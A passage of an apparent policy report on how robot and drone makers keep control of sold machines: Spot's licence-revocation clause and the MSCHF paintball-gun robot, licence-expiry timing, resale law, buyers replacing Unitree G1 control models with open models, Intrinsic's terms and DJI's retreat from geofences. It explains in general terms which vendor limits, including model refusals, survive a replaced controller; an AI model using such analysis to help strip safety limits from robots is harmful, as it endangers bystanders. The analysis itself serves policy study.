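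Late payment isn't one of the four situations listed in clause 11.1, though a customer who pays late owes interest of up to 1.5% a month and may wait longer for further orders. Opening the robot or modifying it without approval isn't listed either, though it voids the warranty. Boston Dynamics could argue that any breach ends the licence, because it grants the licence "subject to" compliance with all the purchase documents. But the terms allow it to disable the robot only for the four listed uses, so a customer would have grounds to contest a shutdown for any other reason.

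The academic rule protects Boston Dynamics' prices, not safety. But a university that did paid inspection work with a discounted Spot would face the same sanction as a customer who mounted a rifle on one.

Unlike a task allowlist, Clause 11.1 lists what Spot may not do and permits everything else. This suits a robot whose customers write their own programs, because Boston Dynamics can't foresee every legitimate job. However, the company must judge each doubtful case after the fact. For example, a police robot sent to a siege may well intimidate the person inside. With police customers, Boston Dynamics relies partly on public disclosure, and requires US forces to publish a policy on surveillance and weapons before their first Spot arrives.

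### Why a rented Spot needs no such clause

Boston Dynamics also rents Spot out. Its *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) forbid weapons, illegal purposes and unstructured home use in almost the same words. They contain no clause on disabling the robot, and the company relies instead on its ownership of the robot.

| | Sale terms (version 1.24) | Lease terms (version 1.16) |
|---|---|---|
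| Owner of the robot | Customer | Boston Dynamics |
| Length of the software licence | Set in the sales order | The rental period |
| Passing the robot on | Resale of the hardware possible, but no transfer of the software | Forbidden without written consent |
| Inspection by the vendor | No such right | On ten days' written notice |
| Sanction for a forbidden use | Licence ends at once, and the vendor may disable the robot | Cancellation, damages and repossession |
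| Explicit right to disable | Yes, for the four listed uses | None |

The lease is stricter in one respect, because Boston Dynamics can declare a default on "credible information" that a customer intends to break a material term, without waiting for the misuse itself. It is less clear about what happens next, since it requires ten days' written notice for all the remedies but also allows Boston Dynamics to repossess the robot "without notice". A customer given the ten days' notice of an inspection could remove a gun from the robot before the inspection took place.

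The missing clause may matter little, because the lease preserves any other remedy the law provides, and many states let lessors make business equipment unusable after a default. Boston Dynamics probably wrote an explicit right to disable into its sale terms because it can't repossess a robot it has sold.

### What happened to the robot with the paintball gun

When sales began, Michael Perry, then Boston Dynamics' vice president for business development, told the Associated Press how the company could respond if a customer broke the conditions. According to Gadgets 360, he said it could cancel the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the licence, whose expiry would eventually deactivate the robot.

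MSCHF, an art collective in Brooklyn, soon gave Boston Dynamics a reason to revoke a licence. The collective bought a Spot for $74,500, fitted a .68-calibre paintball gun to its back and put the robot in a small mock gallery. On 24 February 2021, members of the public took two-minute turns steering the robot and firing the gun over the internet, according to Inquirer Technology's *Art installation showcases robo-dog paintball rampage; Boston Dynamics condemns use of tech* (2021).

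Boston Dynamics had known about the plan for at least a few days and publicly condemned it. MSCHF claimed that the company offered it two more Spots for free if it removed the gun. A Boston Dynamics representative told the Daily Dot only that the company had suggested alternatives, such as an arm that could hold a paintbrush.

MSCHF expected Boston Dynamics to shut its robot down. In Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*, Matthew Rayfield, a programmer at the collective, said the documentation seemed to imply that the company could revoke access, which he found strange for something MSCHF had bought outright. Perry replied that the company couldn't "flip a switch" in the robot but could revoke the licence attached to a serial number. He said the robot could then no longer connect to the company's server for periodic updates and "won't be active anymore", but he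 didn't explain how long that would take. He also said it was "unclear" whether the project broke the terms.

The company's public warning was milder. According to the BBC's *Spot*, the company said it might void the warranty, which would mean no more updates. Vice's *Boston Dynamics* concluded from the company's statement that the manufacturer had no control over a Spot after the sale. Perry's account contradicts this, though the difference would have been hard to see on the day because the event went ahead as planned.

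MSCHF later turned the robot into a sculpture covered in guns. Perrotin's *Spot's Revenge*, the gallery's page for the work, lists the Spot itself among the materials. Accounts differ on why the robot stopped working. Perrotin's page states that Boston Dynamics remotely disabled it "via an undisclosed backdoor", a claim that Animal New York attributes to MSCHF. Other accounts describe the robot wearing out. The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?* says that Spot was no longer working correctly by the end of the event. Jackson (2021), in *A Step Backward For Ogres Everywhere*, a post on a games publisher's blog, describes it stumbling more and more until it lay curled in a corner. Matthew Rayfield's *Spot's Rampage* says only that the robot "didn't make it very long", and Hypebeast's *MSCHF Takes Over Perrotin NYC* (2022) reports that the public's shooting and steering destroyed it.

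Boston Dynamics does not appear to have confirmed that it disabled the robot, and nobody seems to have published a log or an independent inspection. MSCHF also had a motive to blame Boston Dynamics. It had announced before the event that a backdoor would be the reason if its Spot stopped working, and Rayfield said a shutdown would bring "a whole second wave of press".

Gradual stumbling looks more like wear or a slippery floor than a licence check, which would presumably stop the robot outright. The company may still have declined to renew the licence later, as Perry had said it would for harmful or illegal uses. If so, it is wrong to call the method "undisclosed", because he had described it to reporters eight months earlier. A buyer was therefore able to arm a Spot and use it in public despite the maker's objections, but the case isn't good evidence that the maker can disable one.

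The robot's own safeguards didn't help either. A Daily Dot reporter who tried to ram Spot into a stack of boxes found that its obstacle detection prevented a head-on collision. That software checks where the robot is about to walk, and walking around a gallery is ordinary use for a Spot. The harmful part of the task was carried out by a device that MSCHF had added, which the collision check doesn't cover.

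### How long a revoked robot keeps running

How quickly licence expiry takes effect depends on how long the permission lasts. The standard sale terms don't specify this length, so the numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose each permission lasts *L* days and the robot requests a new one only when the old one expires. If the vendor revokes the licence while the robot is offline, the robot can keep running until its current permission expires. That could be almost *L* days if it had just renewed, or almost no time if the permission was about to expire. If the revocation comes at a random moment between renewals, the average is *L*/2 days.

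A short permission stops a misused robot sooner, but it also stops honest customers' robots when their network fails. At a site with six two-day outages a year, a one-day permission would run out during every outage, on average half a day after the connection drops. The robot would then stand idle for a day and a half each time, or nine days a year. A 30-day permission would have only a 2 in 30 chance of running out during a given outage, so the robot would stop an average of 0.4 times a year, for about a day each time.

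| | 30-day permission | 1-day permission |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use after revocation | 30 days | 1 day |
| Average use after revocation | 15 days | 12 hours |
| Stoppages a year from six two-day outages | 0.4 | 6 |
| Idle days a year from those outages | 0.4 | 9 |

The vendor could avoid most false stoppages by renewing a 30-day permission every day. The robot would then keep working through any outage shorter than about 29 days. But someone who took the robot offline on the day the vendor revoked permission could keep using it for nearly 30 days, instead of an average of 15.

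MSCHF's event lasted only a few hours, so revoking the licence when the shooting started would probably have achieved nothing, even with a permission that lasted one day. Boston Dynamics published its statement about four days before the event. If it had revoked the licence then, a one-day permission would certainly have expired before the event, while a 30-day permission would have had about a 13% chance of expiring by then.

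A customer such as a power station or mine would understandably refuse a permission that lasts only one day, because its Spot may work where there is no signal and may be most useful in an emergency that has also cut the network. A vendor could vary the period by customer, but the robots of customers with good reason to work offline for a month would also be the hardest to stop.

### Finding out about misuse

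All these figures count from the revocation, but Boston Dynamics can't revoke a licence until it knows about the misuse. Perry's description begins with "If we find out". Suppose a customer's misuse goes unnoticed for 60 days. The robot would stop an average of 75 days after the misuse began with a 30-day permission, and 60.5 days after with a one-day permission. Shortening the permission from 30 days to one would cut the total by only about a fifth and would cause many more false stoppages.

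MSCHF was unusually easy to catch because it told Boston Dynamics about its plan and invited the public to watch online. A customer who used a Spot to frighten tenants out of a building would be more discreet, and so harder to catch.

Boston Dynamics could learn of such a case in several ways, but each could miss it. The sale terms allow the company to use the robot's logs to answer support requests and improve its products, but don't mention searching them for forbidden uses. A customer who keeps the robot offline may not send any logs. A technician might notice the marks of a gun mount during a repair, but only if the customer sends the robot in. Otherwise the company depends on reports from witnesses, employees and the press.

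Boston Dynamics also avoids the problem by refusing some sales. It checks buyers against US government lists of people and organisations barred from certain trade, and Perry told Digital Trends that he had turned down a lucrative order from a haunted house that wanted Spot for a jump scare. The haunted house had been honest about its plans, but according to the company, MSCHF at first said only that its purchase was for some sort of art project, which was true but incomplete.

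### What a second-hand buyer gets

Boston Dynamics' sale terms let an academic customer resell a discounted Spot to a non-academic institution after two years, or sooner if the customer repays the discount. But the software licence is non-transferable, so a second-hand buyer receives the hardware and whatever software is still on it, without any clear right to run that software or receive updates.

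Two American court decisions bear on whether Boston Dynamics could enforce this against someone who never signed its terms.

The printer company Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Impression Products resold used cartridges that others had refilled, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that a patent holder that sells an item loses its patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions it placed on the sale. Lexmark could still sue its customers for breaking their contracts, but it couldn't use patent law against a later owner.

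Under this rule, once Boston Dynamics has sold a Spot, it can't use its patents on the legs or motors to stop a second owner from using, repairing or reselling the robot. The restrictions on academic resale bind the university that agreed to them, not the company that buys the robot from it.

But the ruling doesn't oblige a vendor to help the new owner. Lexmark had fitted its cartridges with a chip meant to prevent reuse, and the Court did not order it to stop using such chips. A later owner of a Spot can use *Lexmark* to defend itself against a patent claim, but not to demand a new software licence.

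*Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010) is less favourable to a second owner. Timothy Vernor had bought used copies of AutoCAD, a design program, from an architecture firm and offered them for sale on eBay. Normally the owner of a copyrighted work, such as a book, may resell that copy without asking the copyright holder. The federal appeals court for the western states decided that the architecture firm had never owned its copies. It held that a customer is a licensee rather than an owner if the copyright holder:

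1. specifies that it is granting a licence;
2. significantly restricts the customer's right to transfer the software; and
3. imposes notable restrictions on its use.

The firm couldn't give Vernor rights it didn't have, so neither he nor his buyers owned the copies. Buyers who installed the program would therefore infringe Autodesk's copyright.

Spot's sale terms appear to meet all three conditions. They call the arrangement a licence, forbid any transfer, and restrict use by prohibiting certain uses and allowing the software to be used only with the robot. If a court followed *Vernor*, a second owner might infringe copyright just by starting the robot, because that loads its software into memory.

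This isn't certain. The sale terms choose the law and courts of Massachusetts, where *Vernor* isn't binding, so a judge could decide differently. The AutoCAD software in *Vernor* came on discs separate from the computer, while Spot's software comes inside a machine that is useless without it. The sale terms also define "Product" to include software, then allow academic customers to resell the "Product" under certain conditions. A second owner could reasonably argue that Boston Dynamics had agreed to let the software go with the robot, even though another clause bans transferring it.

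Boston Dynamics may never need to win that argument, because if it declines to renew an expired licence, the robot should eventually stop. The second owner would then have to go to court to get it working again, which would cost a lot compared with the price of a used robot. A careful buyer would ask for a new licence in writing before paying.

The need for a licence also gives Boston Dynamics some control over a buyer it has never met, which a contract alone couldn't give it. The company can ask what a new owner plans to do with the robot, and it can refuse a thief who gives a stolen robot's serial number when reporting a problem. It can also refuse an honest buyer for commercial reasons, such as protecting its sales of new robots.

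### The licence that removes limits

Boston Dynamics uses licences to restrict what customers can do with Spot, but also to sell them more control over it. Its Spot RL Research API licence gives researchers joint-level control, so they can run their own control models on the robot. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error.) Both the sale terms and the lease terms mention this licence, so a customer may be able to use it on a robot that Boston Dynamics still owns.

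With this licence, a customer can replace much of the behaviour that normally makes Spot predictable. The obstacle detection that frustrated the Daily Dot's reporter is part of Boston Dynamics' software, so a researcher who commands the joints directly would probably have to provide their own.

Selling such a licence is reasonable because researchers can't develop a new way of walking if the robot only accepts the old one. The ban on weapons and the other prohibitions still apply, but they exist only in the contract, and the customer now writes the program that controls how the robot moves. Any customer who obtains the licence can therefore bypass the ordinary limits on Spot's movement, and Boston Dynamics doesn't explain in its published terms whom it would refuse.

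## Robots sold for reprogramming: Unitree and UBTECH

Boston Dynamics sells joint-level control of Spot under a special licence. The Chinese manufacturers Unitree and UBTECH go further and sell humanoids to people who want to program them, so they expect some buyers to replace much of the software. If a buyer replaces the vendor's control model, any limit that exists only in that model is lost.

### Unitree's two editions

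Unitree's G1 is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg. The basic edition starts at $13,500 before tax and shipping, down from $16,000 in September 2025. It comes with a hand controller and receives remote updates, but Unitree doesn't offer "secondary development" on it, the industry's term for writing your own programs for the robot. Customers who want to do this need the G1 EDU, whose price Unitree gives only on request. MIT lists a quote of $60,000 for the G1 EDU it bought in December 2025, more than four times the current basic price.

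Some of the price difference pays for hardware. The EDU can have three-fingered hands, while the basic G1 has none, and buyers can add a more powerful computer. The EDU's arm carries about 3 kg instead of 2, and its warranty lasts 18 months instead of 8. This makes it hard to tell how much a customer pays just for permission to program. Unitree also doesn't explain whether the basic G1 lacks a programming interface or has one that Unitree has switched off, in which case this limit too is only a matter of permission.

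Unitree calls the G1 a "civilian robot" and asks users not to make "dangerous modifications". Its stricter disclaimer for robot dogs bans unauthorised disassembly and modification. Users also promise not to support terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or military purposes that endanger national security, and they accept responsibility for whatever happens. The disclaimer does not mention disabling a misused robot. The closest it comes is a warning that people under trade sanctions may be unable to register or use Unitree's services.

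### UBTECH's filing rule

UBTECH imposes more requirements on customers for its Walker Tienkung humanoid. The *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP) for Walker Tienkung Products* initially limits the robot to research, so a customer may not put it straight to work in a factory, a shop or a promotion. The customer may use it commercially only after secondary development that complies with the law for the intended setting, and must obtain any certificates and bear all the risk.

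Before starting that development, the customer should file a plan with UBTECH that lists the team, tools, schedule and data sources. The definition of secondary development includes training models on the customer's own data, so replacing the control model would require a filing too. Developers must not "maliciously modify safety mechanisms or functional limits". UBTECH doesn't define "maliciously", so a researcher who raises a speed limit for an experiment may reasonably think the word doesn't apply.

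If nobody files a plan, UBTECH reserves the right to limit use of the robot and to demand that the customer restore it to its original state. For violations in general, it can suspend or end the right to use the robot and revoke a developer's registration. The policy does not specify whether UBTECH would do this remotely or by written notice.

UBTECH also relies on customers to report misuse. Whoever deploys the robot must track its position and movements, halt it if they suspect misuse, and notify the company. But the organisation that deploys the robot can also be its user, in which case it would have to report its own misuse.

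### How a buyer replaces the control model

A laboratory can replace the control model on a G1 EDU without breaking any lock, because Unitree sells this edition for that kind of work. For example, the laboratory might want the robot to put a plate of fruit in a refrigerator, one of the tasks that *Z-sight* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested on a real G1.

The laboratory starts with the official programming interface, which covers both high-level motion and basic motor control, according to Unitree's *SDK Introduction*. With high-level commands, the laboratory's program sends a walking speed and Unitree's software works out the steps, according to a reply in the robot shop forum thread *Current Unitree G1 capability?*. With direct motor control, the laboratory's program must keep the robot upright.

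It also needs a computer that can run a large model, either a module on the robot or a workstation nearby. Ye and colleagues used a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming.

The laboratory then downloads a published control model and adapts it to the G1's body. For the refrigerator task, an operator in a VR headset steered the robot through the job 57 times while a computer recorded the camera images, joint positions and commands. Each demonstration took about 84 seconds, so the recordings last about 80 minutes. The simplest of the six tasks needed only 16 minutes of recordings. Ye and colleagues then trained the models further on these recordings, a step called fine-tuning.

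Their model plans three seconds of movement at a time. A separate learned controller, SONIC, turns the plan into balanced whole-body motion, which it adjusts 50 times a second. Unitree made the robot, but other people developed both the model that chooses its movements and the controller that keeps it upright.

Someone who wants to misuse a robot may not need a new model, because an operator wearing a headset can control the robot instead.

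### How well the open models work

Anyone can download several general control models. Physical Intelligence, an American developer of such models, published the code and learned parameters of its π0 model in 2025 and added an improved version, π0.5, that September. The company trained the models on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. However, it had developed π0 for its own robots and warned other users that the model "may or may not work for you".

 

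That warning comes from the notes to Physical Intelligence's published code. NVIDIA has released its GR00T models, most recently N1.7, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Academic researchers have added Ψ0, an open model made specifically for humanoids.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned four existing models and their own, Z-sight, on the same G1 recordings, then ran ten trials of each task.

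| Model | Success over six tasks | Toy dog into a box | Fruit into a refrigerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 27% | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 37% | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Ψ0 | 40% | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fast-WAM | 53% | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Z-sight | 73% | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ye and colleagues had an interest in their own model doing well, and ten trials are too few to rank models with similar scores. Still, it is plausible that the older models manage short jobs but often stall after the first stage of a longer one.

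More demonstrations raise success rates, at least in simulation. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned six models from the π and GR00T families to control a simulated arm. On one set of ten tasks, 50 demonstrations in total produced success rates between 31% and 94%, depending on the model. With all 432 demonstrations, five of the six models reached 97% to 99%. π0.5 needed the fewest demonstrations in these simulations but did worst on Ye and colleagues' real humanoid, so a buyer evidently can't rely on a benchmark for arms to choose a model for a humanoid.

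Other work on the G1 also suggests that adaptation is feasible but takes some effort. *Language-Forcing* (2026) used 200 demonstrations for each of five tasks. *DiffGR00T* (2026) needed new demonstrations recorded in the places where its robot would work, and it describes the result as "not a zero-shot transfer", meaning that the model didn't work in a new setting without them. In *HITCH* (2026), a fine-tuned model completed 13 of 20 carrying attempts and 6 of 10 navigation attempts on a real G1.

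*VioLA* (2026) comes closer to a ready-made replacement for Unitree's software. It builds on GR00T N1.7 and runs on a G1 without fine-tuning for each task, though the test tasks resemble those in its training data. Some of that data comes from Unitree, which is therefore helping others replace its software.

The newest models may be less open. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models through a test version of an online service. Customers can fine-tune a model and use it to control their own robots, but the model runs on the company's servers. Physical Intelligence could therefore refuse a customer or cut off access, which would give it some of the control that the robot's maker had lost. It can't stop someone who has already downloaded π0.5 from using that model.

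### Which limits survive

What remains after a buyer replaces the control model depends on where the vendor put each limit.

| Limit | After the replacement |
|---|---|
| Usage rules in the vendor's cloud | Gone, unless the new program also checks them |
| Refusals in the vendor's control model | Gone |
| Balance and collision checks in the vendor's motion software | May remain with high-level commands, but direct motor control can bypass them |
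| Torque and temperature limits in the motor controllers | May remain, if the vendor put them there and nobody changes the motor software |
| Battery capacity and its protective electronics | Remain until someone changes the battery |
| Strength, reach and the lack of hands | Remain until someone changes the hardware |

Unitree doesn't publish enough information to place all the G1's limits in this table. For example, it lists a maximum torque of 90 newton-metres for the basic G1's strongest joint and 120 for the EDU's, but describes both versions' motors in the same words. The EDU may have stronger parts, or the basic G1 may have a software cap, which an update could raise.

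As with NEO, the physical limits mostly reduce how much harm the robot can do, without confining it to particular tasks. The battery lasts about two hours, which limits how long the robot can do harm but doesn't prevent harm during that time. The basic G1's lack of hands comes closest to a task limit, because it rules out most work with objects.

Unitree may also keep some influence through updates. Adding a computer to a G1 leaves the original one in place, so Unitree could perhaps change or close the programming interface on a robot that stays online.

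### Terms that follow the software

Intrinsic can control how customers use a robot without making or owning it. Its operating system, IntrinsicOS, runs on approved equipment owned by its customers or their clients, and the licence covers a fixed number of machines.

Besides the monthly check-in, Intrinsic requires customers to install critical updates within 15 days. If they don't, Intrinsic can suspend their access or push the update to their equipment. Critical updates include fixes for security holes and injury risks, and anything else Intrinsic designates as critical for continued operation and security. Intrinsic's *Robotic Operating Terms of Service*, apparently an older version, contain no such clause and leave the interval between check-ins to the technical documentation.

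An engineering firm that builds a robot cell with IntrinsicOS and sells it to a factory must bind the factory by contract to Intrinsic's acceptable-use rules, its ban on high-risk uses and its updates. The firm must also monitor the factory's compliance and report violations. Under Intrinsic's *Platform Terms of Service*, if the firm stops paying and Intrinsic suspends its main account, both IntrinsicOS and the firm's programs may stop working, even on computers in the factory. The firm's contract with the factory can't give the factory any rights to enforce against Intrinsic.

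The factory would still own the robot arm and could install other software. But the engineering firm must remove every part that belongs to Intrinsic before reusing its own work outside Intrinsic's services, so the factory might have to pay for a new program. Intrinsic's control therefore depends on how much it would cost the customer to leave. That cost could strongly deter a customer whose robot cell took months to program, while the owner of a G1 running a downloaded model may face no similar cost.

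### Who can stop the third buyer?

The American reseller RobotLAB places its own restrictions on customers. Under its *Terms and Conditions*, the manufacturer's terms apply to every robot except the NAO and Pepper models, which RobotLAB's own terms cover entirely. RobotLAB also forbids customers to resell their robots or modify the hardware.

If a school buys a programmable humanoid from RobotLAB and sells it to a start-up, which later sells it to a collector, RobotLAB could sue the school for breaking its promise but has no contract with the collector. RobotLAB's terms are unclear about where it would bring a claim against the school, because one part requires arbitration and another names the courts of Tarrant County, Texas. The clause binding "successors" is part of a waiver of liability, and someone who buys a used robot doesn't normally take over the seller's contracts.

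The manufacturer might try to enforce its terms directly against the collector. UBTECH applies its policy to anyone who buys, leases or uses a Walker Tienkung, and Unitree treats anyone who uses one of its robot dogs as having accepted its disclaimer. Whether a court would hold the collector to these terms may depend on whether the collector saw them. Under the American resale cases discussed for Spot, patent law would give the manufacturer little help, and it is uncertain how much software copyright would help.

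As with Spot, the manufacturer is more likely to rely on what the new owner still needs from it, such as repairs, updates or a developer account. Intrinsic is in a stronger position because it could stop serving an unlicensed machine at the monthly check-in. If the collector's robot runs an open model on a local computer and needs no account, the manufacturer may have only spare parts to withhold.

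### The case for open robots

Openness clearly benefits research. Z-sight, *HITCH*, *DiffGR00T*, *VioLA* and *Language-Forcing* all appeared in October and November 2026 and involved a real G1. Because Ye and colleagues could install competing models on the same robot, they could measure the failure rates of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 themselves instead of relying on the developers' claims. That kind of test would be much harder on a closed robot.

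Openness also encourages competition, because a company can develop a control model without building a robot, and a customer can switch to a better model without buying new hardware. Physical Intelligence (2026) makes a similar argument for its own service, comparing it to the language models that app developers use instead of training their own. But a customer who relies on that service depends on the model's vendor instead of the robot's manufacturer. A model on the customer's own computer keeps working if a vendor raises prices, changes its terms or closes.

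The argument from repair is good in principle, but neither manufacturer fully accepts it. Unitree bans "informal maintenance" of its robot dogs, and UBTECH tells customers not to attempt their own repairs, so a buyer may be allowed to reprogram how a robot walks but not to repair it.

The main objection is that dangerous users get the same freedom as researchers. For now, closing the models would probably prevent little harm, because they often fail and a person wearing a headset can already make the robot do most of what its body allows. This argument for open models will weaken as the models improve, because a downloaded model can run on any number of robots, while a person in a headset can steer only one at a time.

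## Limits on where a machine may go: DJI's flight restrictions

In 2013, the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, began using software to keep its customers' drones away from airports, prisons and government buildings. In 2024, it began replacing these geofences with warnings. This is probably the longest large-scale trial of a vendor's limit on mobile machines it had already sold. No law required the limit, which covered only where a drone flew, unlike the limits on NEO and Spot.

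### How the blocks worked

A DJI drone found its position by satellite navigation and compared it with an onboard map of zones. In a Restricted Zone, also called a no-fly zone, the software blocked flight unless DJI had unlocked the area. Pilots could unlock some other zones themselves, and in warning zones the flight app only showed an alert.

DJI expanded its map of no-fly zones by remote update. By January 2015, its drones were already blocked from flying around some 700 airports, according to the Associated Press (2015). That month, an employee of a US intelligence agency, flying a DJI drone for private reasons, crashed it in the White House grounds. Within days, DJI promised what it called a mandatory update, which would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports (Kedmey, 2015). In 2018, it redrew its airport zones,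 using "bow tie" shapes to protect the approaches to runways, according to the pilots' association AOPA.

A new map reached a drone only if the pilot connected the app to the internet and accepted the update. After that, permanent zones worked offline, but temporary ones, such as a ban on flying over a wildfire, required the app to connect again. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, admitted this weakness in *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, Hollister's interview with him for The Verge. He thought a hard block over a fire might stop firefighters' drones but not sightseers', because the sightseers might never have downloaded the restriction.

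Pilots with a good reason to enter a Restricted Zone applied to DJI for an unlocking licence. A person checked every application, and DJI tried to answer within an hour, day or night. The pilot often needed separate permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose automated service could grant it immediately. DJI had a faster programme for police and fire services, but its public safety director, Wayne Baker, said these services still had trouble when pilots moved to another area or changed logins.

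### Why a place is easier to check than a purpose

To enforce the no-fly circle around Washington, the drone's software only had to calculate the distance to the centre and block flight if it was under 15.5 miles. An error of a few metres in the satellite position would hardly matter, and the software didn't need information about the pilot or the purpose of the flight. There is no test this simple for enforcing a task allowlist on a home robot like NEO.

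The check is easy because it uses position as a rough substitute for danger, so it gets some cases wrong. Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, where even a brief, low flight to inspect a roof could need approval from both the FAA and DJI. Yet the software wouldn't stop a pilot outside the restricted zones from hovering a drone at a neighbour's bedroom window. Because the software couldn't check a flight's purpose, DJI needed staff working around the clock to handle legitimate exceptions by judging who was asking and why.

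Geofences also depend on accurate maps. DJI based its airport zones on an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's data, which confused pilots about where they could fly. DroneXL (2026) reports that heliports are often missing from aviation charts and drone planning tools, although nearly 30% of the drone positions in an FAA-funded monitoring project were closer to a heliport than to an airport.

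Some restricted places can't go on a map. In January 2026 the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet horizontally of certain government facilities and vehicles, including Department of Homeland Security convoys. News photographers complained that they had no practical way to recognise unmarked or rented vehicles. The FAA replaced the ban with a cautionary notice in April, according to PetaPixel's *FAA Lifts Blanket Aerial Ban It Placed to Protect ICE Activity* (2026). A geofence could have enforced the ban only if the agencies had published their vehicles' positions live, which they were unlikely to want to do.

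NEO's off-limits rooms are a kind of geofence too, but they wouldn't stop the robot from picking up a knife in any other room.

### From blocks to warnings

DJI began replacing its no-fly zones with warnings in January 2024, in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. It added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June and the rest of the EU in January 2025. On 13 January 2025 it extended the change to most of its consumer and business drones in the United States (DJI, 2025). There, it replaced its own map with the FAA's official data and turned the former Restricted Zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app still displays an alert in these zones, but the pilot can dismiss it, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). In November 2025 DJI began converting its remaining no-fly zones worldwide, and it planned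 to close the unlocking service in early 2026.

DJI mainly argued that the pilot is responsible for a flight. Welsh said that a Cessna doesn't prevent its pilot from entering restricted airspace either. DJI also wanted to end the double approvals, especially for rescuers, though neither Welsh nor Baker could name a case in which someone had died because of the wait for an unlock. Welsh said that the burden on staff had been growing "exponentially" but denied that saving money was the focus. DJI also denied that the change was linked to its political troubles in the United States, where it faced a possible ban on new products.

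DJI also said its geofences had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". This is hard to reconcile with a system that made pilots wait for DJI to unlock their drones even when they already had the FAA's permission.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. In posts quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, he warned particularly about pilots who know little about airspace rules. DJI argued that authorities could now rely on Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone much as a number plate identifies a car. But US rules don't require Remote ID on drones under 250 grams, so these drones lost their hard blocks without necessarily broadcasting an identity.

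Hollister asked why DJI hadn't kept the blocks for the most sensitive places, such as the White House and nuclear power plants. Welsh said that DJI had considered this but wanted to leave the decision with the operator everywhere. Baker added that military bases put up their own barriers to cars and don't depend on carmakers. Baker's point about who should pay for protection is fair, but drones can fly over a fence, and detection equipment costs money at every site, whereas DJI's map had covered thousands of sites at once.

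The FAA doesn't require manufacturers to install geofences. It told Hunterbrook that drone operators must follow its rules and obtain any authorisation they need (*China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*). In 2025 it fined some operators and suspended or revoked the licences of others for unsafe or unauthorised flights (FAA, 2026). The White House has pushed for flight restrictions in machine-readable form (Drone Industry Review, 2025). This would make geofences easier to build, but manufacturers can still choose not to build them.

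### Sightings before and after

Anyone measuring the effect of the change will probably start with the reports of drones near airports that the FAA collects from pilots, the public and police. Airspace Watch (2025) gives 411 reports for the first quarter of 2025, about 25.6% more than a year earlier, which implies roughly 327 for the same quarter of 2024. The later figures come from *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026).

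| Period | Reported sightings near US airports | DJI's US system |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | About 327 | Hard blocks |
| January to March 2025 | 411 | Warnings from 13 January |
| April to June 2025 | 617 | Warnings |
| January to March 2026 | 320 | Warnings |
| April to June 2026 | 601 | Warnings |

Reports rose in the first months after the change, but a year later they were back to about the level of early 2024. The near-doubling in Magill's headline compares winter with spring, when reports jump anyway. The figures aren't good evidence for either side, because the FAA counts reports, not confirmed drones, and doesn't separate DJI's drones from others or adjust for the number of flights. Hollister also described public fear of drones as unusually high in early 2025, which may have led people to report more.

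Drone sightings over US wildfires rose sharply in 2025, but the removal of DJI's permanent zones is unlikely to be the main cause, because those zones never covered fires. The US Forest Service recorded 218 sightings over active fires that year, more than the 125 of the previous seven years combined, according to *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026). In the best-known case, a small DJI drone tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles days before DJI announced the US change. The area was in a zone that pilots could unlock themselves.

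Radio sensors provide better data than eyewitnesses. Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues used them to track drones near several airports for *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA. They predicted that removing the geofences would increase incursions, but their data end in November 2024, so they call the actual effect unknown. A follow-up project collected data until November 2025. In areas where the FAA publishes altitude limits, 58% of flights exceeded them, which DroneXL argues DJI's geofences used to prevent.

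The earlier data cast doubt on that argument. Wallace and colleagues recorded drones' position signals near the airport at Terre Haute, Indiana, while DJI's hard blocks were still in force. Of the signals from inside the mapped area, 38% came from drones above the FAA's altitude limits. The two percentages aren't comparable, because one is a share of flights and the other a share of signals, and some pilots may have had special permission. Still, many drones were evidently flying too high before DJI removed any blocks. In 2018, researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had suggested that DJI add the FAA's altitude limits to its geofences.

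None of these figures allow a fair comparison. That would require the same sensors at the same sites before and after the change, with other makers' drones as a control group. The gradual European rollout offered a good opportunity for such a comparison, since in early 2024 some countries had hard blocks and others had only warnings. DJI says the EU change produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it published no figures with that claim.

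### Accidents and determined misuse

Some users flew past the limits with altered software. Welsh acknowledged that the system "was never going to stop a bad actor", and said this was why regulators had never made geofencing compulsory. Regulators instead relied on training, flight permissions, Remote ID and penalties for pilots. These measures don't depend on the map in the drone, but someone willing to alter its software may also be willing to ignore them.

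Most users probably never tried to evade the blocks. Nobody seems to have counted those who did, but many pilots who ran into a block asked permission, as DJI reported a "huge volume" of legitimate unlocking requests. Someone filming a house for sale had little to gain from evasion, which took effort. Such a pilot was more likely to fly too close to an airport without knowing it was there, and a block prevented that mistake even if the pilot ignored every warning.

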